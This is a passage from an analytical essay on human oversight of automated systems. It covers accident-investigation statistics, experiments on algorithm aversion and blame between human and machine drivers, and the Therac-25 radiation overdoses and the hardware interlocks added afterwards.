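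Green's second objection concerns blame. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. The chief also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that the chief and the vendors, who had chosen to deploy the system, bore more of the responsibility. A rule that puts a person in charge of each decision can shield the people who chose to use the system from blame.

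Defenders of oversight have some good replies. Much of Green's evidence concerns people trying to improve individual predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Someone who is bad at that may still notice that a machine has malfunctioned and stop it, at least if the fault is visible and there is time. Green also acknowledges a study in which child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania overrode many of an algorithm's errors. And some people want a human decision for reasons other than accuracy, such as having someone consider their individual circumstances. A reviewer who approves whatever the machine recommends would not do that, so this reply supports better oversight, not just any oversight.

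Improving human oversight may require engineered controls. Green cites promising experiments in which people had to make a preliminary decision before seeing the algorithm's suggestion. Software can enforce this by hiding the suggestion until the person has answered, so the safeguard does not depend on people remembering to think independently first.

Green doubts that training and design can solve the problem completely. He would make agencies justify each high-stakes algorithm in writing, with evidence that any proposed oversight works, and obtain public approval before using it. He thinks officials who do not trust an algorithm without frequent human overrides should improve it, or stop using it if they cannot improve it enough.

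## Counts of causes and remedies in investigation reports

Hospital investigators recommend training and rules more often than any other remedy, although safety engineers rank both near the bottom. The investigators seldom propose automatic checks, and they propose closer human supervision about as seldom. These findings come from studies that categorise the causes and recommendations stated in large numbers of investigation reports. Similar studies of transport accidents show how often investigators blame the operator, but the results depend a good deal on what the researchers count.

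### How often investigators blame the operator

Many people who work in safety share Woods and Cook's view that investigators blame whoever was closest to the accident and look no further. Holden (2009) writes in *People or systems?* that students now learn that accidents arise from many interacting parts of a work system, but that person-centred approaches still prevail in safety management.

In *On the Prevalence of Organizational Factors in Recent U.S. Transportation Accidents*, Holloway and Johnson checked the belief against all 114 full accident reports that the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) adopted between 1996 and 2004. The reports cover aircraft, trains, ships, road vehicles, pipelines and hazardous materials, and each states the accident's probable cause and any contributing factors. Each researcher independently split these statements into individual causes and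 sorted them by type.

One report covered a coach that ran off a motorway in New York state in 2002. The Board gave the probable cause as the driver falling asleep after failing to get enough rest. It also listed four contributing factors: a second driver who did nothing to stop him, poor oversight by the coach company, poor oversight by its parent company, and a lack of passenger restraints. Counting only the probable cause puts all the blame on the driver, whereas counting all five causes attributes two to individuals, two to companies and one to design.

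When Holloway and Johnson counted every cause in the 114 reports, individuals accounted for just under a third and organisations, including regulators, for about half. Only 15 or 16 reports, depending on the analyst, cited individuals but no organisation, while at least twice as many cited organisations but no individual. The researchers counted maintenance failures as individual errors, which biased the count against this result. They conclude that the usual complaint is false for the NTSB's major investigations. It is closer to the truth for aviation, where nine of the 30 reports cited individuals but no organisation.

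Counting only probable causes makes crews look worse. Johnson and Holloway applied the same method to reports from Canada's Transportation Safety Board in *‘Systemic Failures’ and ‘Human Error’ in Canadian TSB Aviation Reports* and to shipping accidents in *A Longitudinal Analysis of the Causal Factors in Major Maritime Accidents*. The ranges below show the two analysts' separate results.

| Reports | Human error as a share of probable causes | Human error as a share of contributing factors |
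|---|---|---|
| 21 US highway reports, 1996–2004 | 43–45% | 17–22% |
| 27 Canadian aviation reports, 1996–2002 | 56–75% | 22–28% |
| 22 US maritime reports, 1996–2006 | 24–28% | 17–22% |

In the Canadian reports, company management made up about 1% of probable causes but more than a quarter of contributing factors. Holloway and Johnson (2004), in *Distribution of Causes in Selected US Aviation Accident Reports*, also found that wider issues were more likely to appear as contributing factors than as probable causes. Whether aviation investigators seem to blame mostly the crew can therefore depend on whether the reader counts contributing factors as well as probable causes. The distinction matters less in the maritime reports, where companies and regulators make up about half of both lists.

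The Canadian figures should be read with some caution because Canada's board does not separate probable causes from contributing factors. The analysts had to do this themselves, and they admit that they seem to have been predisposed to see human error as the more obvious cause, so part of the gap may reflect their assumptions. The highway figures avoid this problem because the NTSB makes the distinction in its reports.

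Even then, sorting causes requires judgement. In Arkansas in 2001, a truck with badly maintained brakes hit a school bus, and the NTSB cited the driver's "inability to stop". One analyst recorded this as a human error, but the other did not think the NTSB was blaming the driver.

The counts also depend on the kind of accident. If someone was flying alone for pleasure, for example, there is no employer for investigators to criticise. Johnson and Holloway combined probable causes and contributing factors in aviation reports. In the United States, human error accounted for 37% and organisational causes for 48%, while in Canada the figures were 50% and 22%. They attribute the difference mainly to the larger number of private pilots and small aircraft in the Canadian reports.

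The often repeated claim that human error causes 94% of American road crashes rests on an even narrower count. Researchers at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration assigned each crash in a large survey a single "critical reason", often the last failure in the chain of events, and attributed it to the driver in 94% of cases. The agency warned against reading this reason as the cause of the crash or as a finding of fault. Allowing only one reason per crash would leave the coach company out of the New York case. Neither analyst found any report among the 21 highway reports that cited individuals without also citing an organisation. But the NTSB selects major accidents, often involving commercial vehicles, so its reports are a poor guide to ordinary collisions between private cars.

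*Learning from accident investigations* (2010), Cedergren and Petersen's comparison of three countries, found that most of the causes investigators named were at the level nearest the event, rather than in organisations or regulation. About half the recommendations concerned human factors. Interviews with the investigation boards suggested that boards with broader mandates had more scope to examine an accident from several perspectives.

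None of these counts shows how often investigators blame the decision to delegate a task to a machine. Holloway and Johnson's categories include human error, design, company and regulation, but none is specifically for wrongly delegating a task. Such a finding could be counted under "company" or "design" with many other findings.

Holloway and Johnson doubt that replacing human operators would substantially reduce accident rates, because organisational causes are so common. This seems a little hasty, since removing any one cause may prevent an accident that needs several to happen together. A self-driving coach would have had no driver to fall asleep, however poor the company's oversight. But the company would also have had to oversee the automation, and it might have done that badly as well.

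### What investigators look for

Safety researchers say "what you look for is what you find", meaning that an investigator's assumptions affect the findings. An investigator who thinks accidents start with someone breaking a rule will compare what staff did with the written procedure. Since people rarely follow procedures exactly, the investigator will usually find a breach.

If this is right, investigators with different roles might reach different conclusions about the same event. Wrigstad, Bergström and Gustafson (2017), in *One event, three investigations*, looked for such differences after a death in a Swedish university hospital. The patient was recovering from heart valve surgery in October 2010 and had a temporary pacemaker. Because intensive care was running short of beds, doctors moved the patient to another unit for the night, where staff connected a heart monitor. Nobody marked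 on the monitor that the patient had a pacemaker, and the monitor failed to raise the alarm. A nurse found the patient lifeless during a routine check.

The hospital investigated for four months and produced 14 pages. The health regulator spent two years mainly reviewing the hospital's work. The Swedish Accident Investigation Authority, which usually deals with events such as air and rail accidents, took 33 months and produced 81 pages.

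They reached much the same conclusions. The hospital and the accident authority each named four causes, all from the roughly six hours between the move and the death. Both cited a poor handover between staff, problems with lodging one unit's patients in another, and how staff used the monitor. None of the three bodies examined why Swedish intensive care units were short of beds.

The investigators did not examine how people and the monitor worked together either. The accident authority knew of 17 incident reports about heart monitoring in that unit between 2006 and 2012, and noted that the monitor's Swedish manual was 366 pages long. But the manufacturer had examined the monitor and found no defect, and the investigators turned to what the staff had done.

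Wrigstad and colleagues attribute the agreement to a shared assumption that the hospital was safe as long as everyone followed the rules, so the death must have resulted from someone deviating from them. This is plausible, but the saying is hard to refute, because it would have been supported just as well if the investigations had reached different conclusions. The investigations were also not fully independent, because the authorities that investigated later had access to the hospital's report. The saying also applies to the researchers themselves, who favour a theory of accidents that emphasises whole systems.

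The monitor is still the clearest automation failure in these studies, since it was supposed to detect a dangerous heartbeat and raise the alarm. The hospital proposed changes to working procedures and staff behaviour. The accident authority wanted the regulator to ensure that the hospital adopted and followed a safety management system. An engineer using the hierarchy of controls might instead have asked for a monitor that would not start until someone answered the question about a pacemaker.

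Investigators may also choose causes to suit the available remedies. Researchers who interviewed 22 Swedish investigators from several fields found that many investigations stop at "preventable causes", those that someone can currently do something practical about. An investigator who knows that a hospital will not buy new monitors may have little reason to pursue a cause that only new monitors would fix. The investigator may then name a lack of training as the cause, which makes training look like the natural remedy.

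*The context and habits of accident investigation practices*, a survey of 108 Swedish investigators, found that they spent comparatively little time on recommendations and generally had little support for developing them. Most said they were free from pressure to take an investigation in a particular direction. That answer is compatible with the interviews, because an investigator can rule out an expensive remedy without being asked.

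When an automated system fails, the person nearest to it is particularly exposed to blame. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, calls this person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, an operator may take the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technology and of those who chose to use it.

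The Swedish case fits this description only in part. The staff had not designed the monitor or decided how it should treat pacemakers, and the investigators largely cleared the machine. But the monitor's records showed that someone at the control desk had silenced four red alarms, although staff later said they had noticed none. The staff had some control, even if alarms that go off all night are easy to silence without thinking.

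A machine's records can also make the operator seem at fault. According to *Unreliable numbers*, a device that mishandles a user's correction may log the result as though the user had asked for it. Suppose a nurse types an extra zero into an infusion pump and presses delete, but the pump doesn't register it. The log will show that the nurse ordered ten times the intended dose. An investigator who trusts the log will find human error, and the faulty key will stay in use.

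*Healthcare scandals and the failings of doctors* found that official inquiries mostly emphasised failings in organisations or the wider system, even when set up to examine the wrongdoing of particular individuals. Large inquiries may have more freedom to criticise management than a hospital team investigating its own department. But independence does not guarantee such criticism, since the Swedish accident authority was independent and had 33 months to investigate.

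### What hospitals recommend

The most detailed recent count comes from Australia. *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?* (Bowditch, Molloy and colleagues, 2025) analysed 300 investigations of the most serious incidents in three states in 2022 and 2023. Because a single cause could involve several parts of the health system, the researchers assigned 1,458 labels to 923 causes. Of these labels, 47% referred to people and 19% to organisations. In 32 of the reports, every cause concerned people.

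That 47% covers communication within teams and the patient's own condition as well as mistakes by staff, so it does not measure blame. Another 23% of the labels fell under "tools and technology", but most of these concerned local protocols and job aids. Other kinds of tool accounted for only about 6% of all labels.

Bowditch and colleagues also graded the recommendations using a version of the action hierarchy, in which stronger measures depend less on people's behaviour. They rated 51% as medium, 43% as weak and 6% as strong. The most common type was reviewing or improving a policy, followed by training. Almost every report claimed to take a systems approach.

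One of the study's examples of a strong recommendation was to change an electronic record so that only a doctor of registrar rank or above could authorise changes to the criteria for an emergency call. Software would enforce the rule, but a doctor would still decide whether to approve each change. Sorting recommendations by strength would group this remedy with an interlock that needs no human decision.

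Three other studies list remedies in enough detail to distinguish restored human control from automated safeguards. *Exploring the “Black Box” of Recommendation Generation* (Lea, Lawton and colleagues, 2023) combined earlier studies of hospital investigations in six countries. *Our first review* (Kwok, Mah and Pang, 2020) covered 214 investigations in Hong Kong's public hospitals. *Improvement proposals and actions in medication error reports* (Valkonen, Haatainen and colleagues, 2024) examined five years of medication error reports from a Finnish hospital and recorded what staff said they had done.

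| Remedy | Lea and colleagues: 4,579 recommendations | Kwok and colleagues: 760 recommendations | Valkonen and colleagues: actions in 5,463 reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training or counselling | 1,257 (27%) | 466 (61%) | 1,710 (31%) |
| Rules and policies | 982 (21%) | 68 (9%) | 463 (8%) |
| Software changes or automation | 69 (1.5%) | 15 (2%) | 63 (1.2%) |
| Interlocks and other devices that force the right action | 16 (0.3%) | 2 (0.3%) | 1 (under 0.1%) |
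| Supervision or double checks | 39 (0.9%) | 13 (1.7%) | 63 (1.2%) |

The categories do not match exactly, and the first two columns overlap because Lea and colleagues included the Hong Kong study. The columns still show that the usual remedy in hospitals is procedural. Neither software nor additional human checking is much above 2% in any column. Lea and colleagues rated under 7% of the recommendations that fitted the action hierarchy as strong.

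The figures probably overstate both of the rarer remedies. A software change might only alter a screen's layout, which is not an automated safeguard. A double check often means one nurse checking another's work, which does not restore human control over a machine. But Lea and colleagues also found 656 recommendations too vague to classify, and some of these may have contained something more useful. The Finnish figures are less likely to miss automation, because the researchers classified each report by its strongest action and ranked automation as strong. A report that proposed both a software change and a staff meeting would not have been classified by the meeting.

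Blaming the system instead of the staff does not seem enough to change the remedy. In Hong Kong, investigators attributed 49% of root causes to the system and 46% to staff behaviour, but 82% of their recommendations were weak. This is partly because Kwok and colleagues counted poor training as a system cause, for which more training is the obvious remedy. But investigators sometimes proposed training where it was a less obvious remedy. After a patient received the wrong dose of an antibiotic, investigators blamed unclear communication between a nurse, a dispenser and a pharmacist. They did not say what had been unclear, and they recommended telling staff about the incident at a training forum and a nurses' meeting.

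The most common root cause in Hong Kong was failure to follow a policy or guideline, at 30%. Many investigators called this a "violation", a word safety specialists use only for deliberate rule-breaking, but Kwok and colleagues found that staff had often just forgotten a step or been unaware of the situation. Reminding people of a rule is unlikely to help much if they already knew it and forgot.

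Cost and authority probably explain some of the preference for training. Lea and colleagues suggest that hospital investigators may concentrate on what they think their own hospital can change. Bowditch and colleagues cite research in which investigators doubted that anyone would carry out their recommendations, and managers with tight budgets struggled to endorse them. A ward manager can arrange a training session but may have no power to alter the hospital's software.

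### From hospital errors to automation failures

These counts are better evidence of whether human error leads to automation than of whether automation failures lead back to human control. Most of the incidents were ordinary clinical ones, such as falls and missed diagnoses. Only eight of the 300 Australian incidents were primarily about medical devices or equipment. The rest often involved no machine whose task could be given back to a person, so it is unsurprising that human control was rarely restored. The true number of automation failures may be somewhat higher than eight, since an incident like the Swedish heart monitor case could easily be classified under patient care.

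However, an investigator can recommend automating a manual task after almost any human error. In the spiral built on Bainbridge's work, the owner responds to a finding of human error by automating more. Hong Kong's investigators attributed nearly half of all root causes to staff behaviour, but only 2% of their recommendations were software changes. At least in hospitals, the immediate response to human error is usually to train staff.

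The spiral could still operate more slowly. Hospitals tend to buy large computer systems through separate projects, and years of reports about careless staff might make managers keener to buy them. Detecting this would take a study that followed the same hospitals for years and recorded why they bought each system, because counting the recommendations in individual reports would not show it.

Recommendations also do not always lead to changes in practice. At the Finnish hospital, the person reporting an error could suggest an improvement, a manager could add a proposal, and someone then recorded what the hospital had done. Reporters suggested automation or computerisation 115 times, managers proposed it 32 times, and it appeared 63 times among the recorded actions. Of the 253 reports that began with a strong suggestion of any kind, only 25 ended with a strong action, while 98 ended with a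 weak one and 44 with none. Recording the action was voluntary for most errors, so some changes may have gone unrecorded.

*Decades of failure to prevent harm to patients* describes how hospitals that receive large numbers of weak recommendations have to set priorities, and may carry out some badly and others not at all. *From safety science to operational reality*, a 2026 study of England's national healthcare investigations, also examines the gap between recommendations and practice. It covers 22 reports old enough for the organisations that received the recommendations to have published formal responses, and includes interviews with senior representatives of those organisations. A formal response only states what an organisation intends to do or says it has done.

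There is very little evidence on whether the remedies work. In one study that Lea and colleagues reviewed, managers judging changes in their own hospitals rated 84% of 277 completed actions as having made things better or much better, and none as having made things worse. None of the 11 studies in the review reported comprehensively on whether the same kinds of incident happened again.

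## Experiments on blame, trust and human monitoring

The hospital reports contain little about how people react when a machine fails, but researchers can stage such failures. In their experiments, people who have watched a machine make errors become less willing to rely on it, even when it is more accurate than they are. When a person and a machine both fail, people tend to blame the person somewhat more. The more a machine does, the worse people tend to perform when it breaks down and they have to take over. An owner who brings a person back may therefore reassure customers and staff without preventing the next failure, and that person may be blamed for it.

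### Going back to human judgement

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked 361 people at the University of Pennsylvania to predict how successful MBA students had been, using information from the students' applications. Each prediction was a percentile, so 90 meant a student had done better than 90% of classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same information. Participants first saw how well the model predicted the results of 15 students, how well they did themselves, both, or neither. They then chose whether the model's predictions or their own would determine their bonus for ten more students, at $1 for each prediction within five percentiles of the truth.

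The model was mediocre but more accurate than the participants. Among people who saw both sets of results, the model's predictions were off by 23 percentiles on average and the participants' by 27. People would have earned an average of $1.78 by relying on the model and $1.38 by relying on themselves. Even so, people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than people who had not. Seeing their own larger errors did not make people significantly less likely to rely on their own predictions.

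The researchers then tried a different task, ranking US states by number of airline passengers, in which people made nearly twice as much error as the model. They ran it with 410 people and again with 1,036, because similar earlier experiments had given weaker results. In a final version, 354 people chose between the model and another participant.

The table compares people who saw both sets of results with people who never saw the model's results. The figures are phi coefficients, calculated for this report from the published test statistics. A value of 0 would mean that seeing the model perform made no difference to people's choices, and 1 would mean that it completely determined them.

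| Experiment | Participants | Effect among all who saw both | Effect among those who saw the model do better |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBA students: model or oneself | 361 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Airline passengers: model or oneself | 410 | 0.12 | 0.09 (could be chance) |
| Airline passengers, repeated | 1,036 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| MBA students: model or another person | 354 | 0.23 | 0.15 |

The effect is consistent but mostly small, and it is largest in the first experiment. It falls well short of a wholesale return to human judgement. In the largest experiment, among participants who thought the model more likely than themselves to make a perfect prediction, 55% of those who had seen it perform still bet on it, compared with 63% of those who had not.

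Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) conclude in *Algorithm appreciation* that people prefer algorithmic to human judgement. They point out that the 2015 paper is about the effect of seeing an algorithm err, although other writers often cite it as a measure of how often people use algorithms in general. Most of its participants chose the model when they knew nothing about its performance. Both findings can be true if people start out fairly willing to trust a machine and become less so once they see it make mistakes.

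This may be partly because people expect a person to learn. In a further experiment, 206 participants saw both sets of results and, on average, rated themselves better than the model at learning from mistakes. But their average error barely fell, from 29.1 percentiles over the 15 practice predictions, with feedback after each one, to 28.6 over the ten that followed.

Dietvorst and colleagues offered people a choice between a person and an unchanged model that could not learn or be repaired. After a real automation failure, an owner's engineers can often correct the fault or add an automated safeguard. The results therefore show that errors make people less keen on a model, but not that they would still prefer a person to a repaired model.

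### How little control people ask for

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) later tested a middle option, letting people use a statistical model's predictions but change them within limits. The study asked 288 people to predict high-school students' percentile scores on a maths test and told them that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When people had to accept the model's predictions unchanged or do without them, 32% chose the model. When they could overrule it on ten of the 20 students, 73% chose it, and when they could adjust every prediction by up to ten percentiles, 76% did.

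A second experiment, with 816 people, reduced the size of the permitted adjustment:

| What people could do with the model's prediction | Share who chose the model |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 47% |
| Adjust it by up to 10 percentiles | 71% |
| Adjust it by up to 5 percentiles | 71% |
| Adjust it by up to 2 percentiles | 68% |

People who could adjust the model's predictions by up to two percentiles changed them by only 1.3 on average. The groups that could adjust the model also made more accurate predictions, because more of their members used it.

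In both experiments, participants had only heard that the model was imperfect. In a third, 818 people used the model for ten predictions and were then told how well they had done. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who had been free to modify the model were more satisfied with the process and more likely to choose an algorithm for the next round.

This result is encouraging if the machine is good but people won't use it, and more worrying if the machine has already failed. Someone who can change a prediction by only two percentiles cannot correct one that is wrong by 40. An owner could regain the confidence of staff with a control too weak to stop the next serious error, and their satisfaction would not show whether anyone was in charge.

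People may not be independent of the machine even when they have full control. In the 288-person experiment, one group saw each of the model's predictions and could change it as much as they liked. Their answers were on average eight percentiles from the model's, compared with 19 for people who made their predictions without seeing the model's. The model's influence helped here because the model was better than they were, but the same influence would also draw a reviewer towards a badly wrong answer. That is a reason to take seriously the remedy Green favours, in which reviewers commit to a preliminary answer before they see the machine's.

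### Whom people blame

Awad, Levine and Bonnefon (2020) tested how people assign blame when a person and a machine share control of a car. Participants read about a car with a main driver and a second driver, whose job was to watch and intervene if the main driver made a mistake. Either driver could be a human or a machine. The car killed a pedestrian, and participants rated from 0 to 100 how much each driver was to blame for the death and how much each had caused it.

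When only one driver made a mistake, that driver got most of the blame, whether human or machine. But in all five studies, the human got more blame than the machine when both failed, meaning that the main driver kept going towards the pedestrian and the second driver did nothing.

| Study | Participants | Extra blame for the human, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared cars compared with cars that had two human or two machine drivers | 786 | 16.9 |
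| Shared cars compared with ordinary and fully automated cars | 382 | 17.5 |
| The car had to hit either one pedestrian or five | 389 | 3.6 |
| The story appeared as a realistic newspaper article | 375 | 10.7 |
| The newspaper articles again, with a nationally representative US sample | 2,000 | 2.6 |

The gap in blame runs in the same direction across the studies, but its size varies. The last study is probably the best guide to the American public, and its gap of 2.6 points is close to even blame. The early figures of about 17 points came from people recruited through an online marketplace for small paid tasks, so they are not good evidence of what a typical juror would think.

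In the second study, when a fully automated car failed to avoid the pedestrian, participants gave the car and its maker an average rating of 75.6. When the machine made the same mistake with a human monitoring it, the rating fell to 59.5. Elish's "moral crumple zone" would predict this drop, which gives a company a reason to have a person monitor its machine even if the company doubts that the person will catch any mistakes.

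An automated safeguard can expose its maker to more blame. In another version of the scenario, the human was driving correctly until the machine took over and steered into the pedestrian. Awad and colleagues report that this is the only kind of shared-control crash in which the car is blamed more than the human. A company worried mainly about its reputation might therefore prefer a human monitor, who can take the blame for a missed fault, to an automatic override that might one day make a conspicuous error, even though safety engineers would usually prefer the override.

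All these findings come from short, invented stories. Real accidents involve photographs, lawyers and months of news coverage, and official investigators have time to look for causes beyond the driver, as they often did in the American transport reports that Holloway and Johnson counted. Awad and colleagues are more concerned about juries, which they expect to be too lenient towards manufacturers when driver and car both fail. They suggest that national safety rules may be needed to compensate for this leniency.

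### Whether the person catches the next failure

Bainbridge predicted that people who mostly watch a machine would be poor at taking over from it. Later researchers tested this by varying how much the machine does. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* gives an example of increasing automation. A general alarm signals only that something is wrong, a more automated system identifies the particular problem, and a still more automated one also recommends what to do about it.

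A meta-analysis pooled 18 experiments that compared at least two such degrees of automation, in tasks such as air traffic control and operating drones. For each experiment, the researchers ranked the versions by degree of automation and by how well people performed with them, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of +1 means that performance rose with every step up in automation, and −1 means that it fell with every step up.

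While the automation worked, people generally did better with more of it, with an average correlation of +0.51 across 16 experiments. Nine experiments also measured how well people did when the automation failed completely and they had to do the task by hand. The average correlation was then −0.34, so people who had relied on more automation tended to do worse. They also tended to know less about what was going on, although the evidence for this was more mixed.

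The researchers suspected that the danger increases when a machine goes from analysing information to choosing what to do. Among experiments that compared these two kinds of automation, the average correlation for manual performance after a breakdown was −0.90, but only two experiments measured that performance. This is weak evidence for their advice to keep people involved in choosing actions wherever taking over is a serious concern.

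These correlations show the direction and consistency of the effect, but not how much worse people became. Accidents can still become rarer if the machine fails much less often, as in the invented example earlier. The meta-analysis gives good reason to expect a restored human monitor to struggle, but an owner can't use it to judge whether the whole arrangement has become more dangerous.

The participants may not resemble real operators either. They were students in 14 of the 18 experiments, and no experiment included practice with failures beforehand. An experienced crew that rehearses breakdowns might do considerably better. The automation researchers Jamieson and Skraaning consider the selection of the 18 experiments reasonable. But they argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways nobody can deduce in advance, so laboratory results may not predict how people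 perform in a complicated workplace.

Vasta and Biondi (2025) conducted the study in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* because earlier studies of partially automated cars disagreed. Some found that drivers looked away from the road much more often with the system on. Some also found that drivers had an unsuitable mental workload, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving. A monitor's attention therefore probably depends a good deal on the task and the design, so an owner who adds a monitor should test that person's performance with staged faults instead of assuming it will be good enough.

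Takeovers are also only part of human oversight. Someone checking a report written by an AI system has no alarm or sudden loss of control to signal an error, because a wrong report can look as finished as a right one. The reviewer's problem is closer to that in the prediction experiments, where seeing the machine's answer first drew people towards it.

### From one person's choice to an organisation's

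Suppose an insurer's software wrongly rejects a batch of claims. Customers lose confidence in it and ask for a person. The insurer hires reviewers, who see the software's recommendation before they decide and usually agree with it. When the next bad batch gets through, the public blames the reviewers as well as the software, and the company looks a little better than it would have without them. The experiments make each step plausible, but they used different people and tasks, and none followed a single group through the whole sequence.

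Human control would also cost the insurer far more than it cost laboratory participants. In the first MBA experiment, people who chose human judgement over the model lost an average of 40 cents in bonus pay. If a reviewer needs three minutes per claim and the software handles 10,000 claims a day, checking them all would take 500 hours a day, or more than 60 people on eight-hour shifts. The insurer might sincerely want human control and still decide to check only the largest claims. Even selective checking would be impossible for a system that has to act within a fraction of a second.

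Legal liability could favour either restoring human control or adding automated safeguards. A named reviewer may help the company show that it took care, but a record of reviewers approving bad decisions could help someone suing it. Experiments in which people rate how much fictional drivers are to blame, or choose between two ways of earning a small bonus, can't establish which effect matters more.

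The way an organisation measures success may affect whether it goes back to people. In the 206-person experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues paid some participants for every prediction within 20 percentiles of the truth and others by stricter standards. Those with the easy target were more confident in their own predictions and less likely to choose the model, although the model was no worse. A manager who sets easy targets after a failure might likewise be satisfied with human judgement, but may keep the machine if every error is measured.

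## Therac-25 and the return of hardware interlocks

The Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine for treating cancer with radiation, gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. Three died from the overdoses or from complications. After long resistance, the manufacturer added hardware that could stop the beam whatever the software did, but gave operators very few new decisions to make. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed the events from lawsuits, letters and government files.

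### One machine, two beams

The Therac-25 was a linear accelerator, which speeds up electrons to make a beam that destroys tumours. Electron mode treated tumours near the surface, using magnets to spread the beam over the treatment area. X-ray mode treated deeper tumours by firing the electrons at a target to produce X-rays, which passed through a cone-shaped filter to even out their intensity. The filter absorbed so much of the radiation that X-ray mode needed about 100 times the electron current of electron mode.

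The main danger was that this stronger current would reach a patient with no target or filter in the way. A turntable moved the equipment for each mode into the beam's path, so its position had to match the beam. In a third position, a mirror and a light showed where the beam would fall, and the beam was meant to stay off.

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), which made the Therac-25, had built the earlier Therac-20 with a French company. They based it on a machine that hospitals already used without a computer. The computer only added convenience, and independent circuits and mechanical interlocks guarded against a wrong setting. AECL designed the Therac-25 for computer control from the start and replaced many of these devices with software checks. Leveson and Turner say this practice was becoming more common as companies decided that hardware backups were not worth the expense. In its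 1983 safety analysis, AECL left out software errors, yet it put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in 100 billion.

### The eight-second edit

On 21 March 1986, an operator at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when her patient needed electrons. She moved the cursor up, changed the entry to "e", pressed return several times to keep the other settings, and turned on the beam. Leveson and Turner explain what went wrong, using AECL's own description:

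1. When the cursor first reached the bottom of the screen, the program recorded that data entry was complete.
2. One routine began setting the beam for X-rays. This included adjusting several magnets, which took about eight seconds.
3. The routine was supposed to look for edits during that time. But it looked only while a certain flag was on, and it switched the flag off after the first of several short waits.
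4. The operator changed the mode and returned to the bottom of the screen within the eight seconds. The routine missed the change and left the beam set for X-rays.
5. Another routine, running at the same time, used the new entry to put the turntable in the electron position.
6. Nothing in the program compared the turntable with the beam settings, so the screen showed "beam ready".

Later simulations suggested that the patient received 16,500 to 25,000 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation) in less than a second, instead of the prescribed 180. The fault occurred only when the operator typed quickly, so the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, had to practise before he could reproduce it at will.

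The Therac-20 had the same fault, which makes it a good comparison. At a radiation therapy school in Chicago, fuses blew and breakers tripped on a Therac-20 as often as three times a week whenever new students began using it. Frank Borger, the physicist there, traced this to the students' odd ways of editing the settings. The machine's protective circuits kept the beam from turning on, so an error that killed people in Texas was only a nuisance in Chicago. The two machines differed in other ways, but it is clear how the circuits prevented harm. The circuits also helped to hide the fault. Fuses had been blowing since the school acquired the machine, but nobody connected this with the software until the Texas accidents.

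### The counter that returned to zero

A different fault caused the last overdose, in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. The operator had put the turntable in the mirror position to check that the patient was correctly aligned. He then gave the "set" command, which should have returned the turntable to its treatment position. Leveson and Turner describe the fault as follows:

1. While the operator prepared the treatment, a set-up routine ran several hundred times and added one to a counter each time.
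2. If the counter held any number except zero, the program checked the turntable before allowing the beam. If it held zero, the program skipped the check.
3. The counter occupied one byte of memory, so it could not go above 255. On every 256th pass it returned to zero.
4. The operator gave the command at just that moment. The program skipped the check and turned on the full beam with the mirror still in place.

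The patient may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86. If the timing of the command was random, the chance that the variable was zero at that moment was about one in 256. Someone who tested the command ten times would have had a 96% chance of seeing nothing wrong. AECL changed the program to set the variable to a fixed nonzero number.

### From denial to a corrective action plan

AECL at first denied that its machine could be responsible. After the first accident, in Georgia in June 1985, its engineers told the hospital's physicist that the fault he suspected was impossible. Seven weeks later, a patient in Hamilton, Ontario, received an estimated 13,000 to 17,000 rads. AECL could not reproduce the failure, but it suspected one of the three microswitches that sensed the turntable's position. It changed how the machine read the switches and claimed that safety had improved by "at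 least five orders of magnitude", a factor of 100,000. Yet it told the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it could not be sure of the cause. Leveson and Turner think a software error was more likely.

The claim itself caused harm because it led hospital staff to overlook an overdose. When a patient in Yakima developed striped burns in December 1985, staff considered her chemotherapy as a possible cause and even X-rayed her heating pad. The hospital's physicist later wrote that they had not suspected an overdose because AECL had just made the machine so much safer. AECL told them that neither a malfunction nor an operator's error could have caused the injury.

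After the March accident in Tyler, AECL's engineers again said an overdose was impossible and suggested an electrical problem. An independent firm found none, and the centre resumed using the machine on 7 April. Four days later the same operator made the same quick correction, and a second patient received a fatal overdose. This time she remembered what she had typed, and she and Hager worked out how to reproduce the error.

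AECL then told hospitals to stop using the cursor-up key, remove its cap and fix its contacts open with electrical tape. The tape was a crude but sensible precaution because it worked even if an operator forgot the instruction. But the FDA objected that AECL's letter described neither the defect nor the hazard. The agency declared the machine defective and demanded a corrective action plan.

AECL submitted its first plan in June 1986 but had still not installed the changes when the last Yakima accident happened seven months later. Its quality assurance manager said the changes would have prevented that accident, although AECL had drawn them up in response to a different fault. AECL's claim about the microswitches gives some reason to doubt its word, but the reasoning here is sound, because a circuit that cuts off a dangerously strong beam works even if nobody knows which line of code is wrong.

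The FDA concluded that software alone could not ensure safety, and it insisted on a hardware interlock for the turntable. In February 1987, at the request of American and Canadian regulators, AECL advised hospitals to stop using the machine for routine treatment, and this advice stood until August. AECL had already told operators to confirm the turntable's position by eye before each treatment, but Leveson and Turner quote the FDA's view that a significant risk remained even if hospitals followed AECL's interim instructions.

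Operator error is not among these explanations, so the case does not fit the spiral in which a finding of human error leads to more automation. Leveson and Turner fault AECL for removing the hardware interlocks, trusting its software and risk estimates too much, and failing to follow up reports of accidents. This comes close to blaming the decision to delegate to software, but they object to making software solely responsible for safety, and they call it overly pessimistic to conclude that such machines should not use software at all.

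### What the final plan changed

AECL issued the fifth and final version of its plan in July 1987. Most of its measures fit into the five classes of remedy:

| Class of remedy | Measures in the final plan |
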